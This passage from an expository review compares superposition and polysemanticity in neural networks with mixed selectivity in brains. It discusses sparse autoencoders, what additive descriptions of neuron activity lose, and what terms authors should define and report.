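*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises the superposition hypothesis as the view that polysemanticity arises from the limited width of networks. If we take that as a definition, every polysemantic neuron becomes evidence that the network has too few neurons to represent its features separately. The prefrontal neurons are a counterexample, because they mixed three task variables in a population easily large enough to represent each one separately.

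Artificial networks can also mix features when they have more neurons than features. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a trained network that did this, and suggests it happened because far more solutions have overlapping codes than separate ones. If each of 8 features uses 2 of 16 neurons, for example, each feature has 120 possible pairs, and only about one in 526,000 of the 120⁸ possible arrangements gives every feature two neurons that no other feature uses. Training doesn't choose arrangements at random, but it may be unlikely to reach one without overlaps if an overlapping one works well enough.

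Measures of superposition can also overstate how many concepts share the same neurons. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that they can count a response to one word with several meanings, such as "bank", as a response to several concepts.

Finding directions that are easier to interpret than neurons isn't enough to show superposition. Klindt and colleagues found such directions in a layer of 256 neurons by clustering similar activity vectors. Their main analysis used 256 directions, and they saw no clear difference in interpretability with 128 or 512. The result is therefore not evidence that the layer needs more directions than it has neurons.

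Researchers can reasonably infer crowding from mixing once they have recovered more features than there are neurons, as in the toy networks. The inference is stronger if the features move apart when the layer gets wider, one of the tests in the earlier diagnostic table.

### Will a sparse dictionary recover what a mixed population represents?

A sparse dictionary, such as the set of directions a sparse autoencoder learns, can recover the features when activity is a sum of feature directions, few features are active at once, and the layer is wide enough. In a balanced experiment, too many task variables are usually active at once to meet the second condition.

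Suppose a population adds two features, *a* and *b*, whose directions have length 1 and are at right angles. When both are present, a dictionary with one unit for each feature needs a total strength of 2. A third unit pointing halfway between them can produce the same activity with a strength of √2 (about 1.41). If each feature is independently present on half of inputs, adding this unit lowers the average total strength from 1 to 0.85. An autoencoder that penalises total strength can therefore reduce its penalty by learning a unit for "*a* and *b*", even though no neuron in the population computes that combination. If each feature is present on only 1 percent of inputs, the saving falls from about 15 percent to 0.3 percent.

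*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) gives a more general theory of this problem, in which it depends on how often two features are present together, even if they are uncorrelated. A neuroscientist who fits a sparse autoencoder to data from a balanced experiment could therefore find apparent combinations in an additive population.

When neurons mix variables nonlinearly, the dictionary may learn one unit for each experimental condition. It would then reproduce the activity perfectly, but the researcher would still have to work out which variables define the conditions. A dictionary is more likely to be informative if the combinations of variables are sparse, as in the layers described earlier that pack many ANDs into fewer neurons.

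### Does unmixing neurons lose anything?

Mixing can do more than save space, so replacing the neurons with a list of separate features can lose something important. For example, in the earlier population of three neurons that carry *a*, *b* and *a* AND *b*, a downstream cell uses the AND signal to compute exclusive-or as *a* + *b* − 2 × AND, with a threshold of 0.5.

Now we describe the population using only separate contributions from *a* and *b*. This description fits the first two neurons perfectly. When all four conditions are equally common, the best additive approximation of the AND neuron is 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* − 0.25. The table shows what the downstream cell receives if we replace the real activity with this description.

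| *a* | *b* | AND neuron | Additive approximation | Total from real activity | Total from additive description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

The total is now the same in every condition, so the cell no longer carries any information about exclusive-or. Retraining its weights would not help, because the description is additive and contains no interaction between *a* and *b*. Yet the description explains 91 percent of the population's variance, and both *a* and *b* can still be read out perfectly. If each feature were present on only 1 percent of inputs, the best additive description would explain 99.5 percent of the variance and still omit the interaction.

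A similar loss occurs when a scene contains several objects. Klindt and colleagues point out that adding the directions for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same sum for a blue triangle with a red square as for a blue square with a red triangle. The sum shows which properties are present but not which color goes with which shape.

Unmixing is harmless if the description reproduces the activity exactly, for instance by including a unit for AND, or if no later neuron uses what the description leaves out. In superposition, removing an interaction can correct an error. But Black and colleagues argue that a complete list of sparse features doesn't fully explain a network. Each combination of active features interferes in its own way and may push different neurons over their thresholds, so we also need to know how the next layer responds to these combinations.

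### What the two fields can share

Klindt and colleagues still make a good case for the fields to share a framework, which they developed further in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026). They start from identifiability theory, which studies when a network must recover the variables that produced its inputs. Under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify objects recovers those variables up to a linear transformation. Sparse coding can then separate the variables, and people or automated substitutes can check whether the results make sense.

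In an image network, the activity for a picture of an elephant plus the activity for a picture of a pink ball was close to the activity for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, this additivity was significant in the network's activity but not in the pixels. In a 2012 study that Klindt and colleagues review, a sparse code for words predicted brain scans about as well as a standard compressed code. But people's precision on a test of interpretability was 92 percent with the sparse code, compared with 46 percent with the compressed one.

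The identifiability theorem assumes as many variables as neurons, but sparse coding matters most when variables outnumber neurons. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch between the steps of their framework and list the problem of the blue triangle and red square as unsolved. Their framework is therefore most useful for the additive part of a population's activity, and researchers need a separate test for interactions.

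He and colleagues propose that neuroscientists and interpretability researchers borrow from each other. Neuroscientists usually look for fewer underlying factors than there are neurons, and sparse autoencoders could help them look for more. Interpretability researchers could use neuroscience methods that search activity for variables chosen in advance, for example to separate a sentence's grammar from its meaning. Artificial networks are also much easier to alter than brains, so they are a good place to try the experiments on interactions that neuroscientists have found difficult.

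"Distributed representation" is a neutral term for what the two fields have in common, which is information spread over many neurons. Templeton and colleagues describe superposition as one type of distributed representation. Researchers can use the general term when they know that neurons share information but not why.

### What to state before using either term

Even closely related papers define superposition differently. Klindt and colleagues (2025) require a linear representation in which at least two feature directions are not at right angles, so two features in two neurons could qualify. Liu and colleagues require fewer neurons than features. Authors should therefore state their definition and give the facts a reader needs to check whether it is met.

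| Term | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| Polysemantic neuron | Which inputs they examined, and why they consider the features unrelated |
| Mixed selectivity | Which task variables they used, whether the mixing is linear or nonlinear, and how large the interaction is |
| Superposition | How many features they can recover from how many neurons, with which decoder and how accurately, and how often each feature is active |

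A paper that compares the two also needs to specify what the downstream neurons have to compute, because recovering individual stimuli, which averaging makes harder, is a different task from classifying combinations of them. Shi and colleagues make this point about Orhan and Ma's work.

Liu and colleagues could have written that prefrontal neurons respond nonlinearly to combinations of three task variables, and stated separately their assumption that brains use an additive code to store more sparse features than they have neurons.
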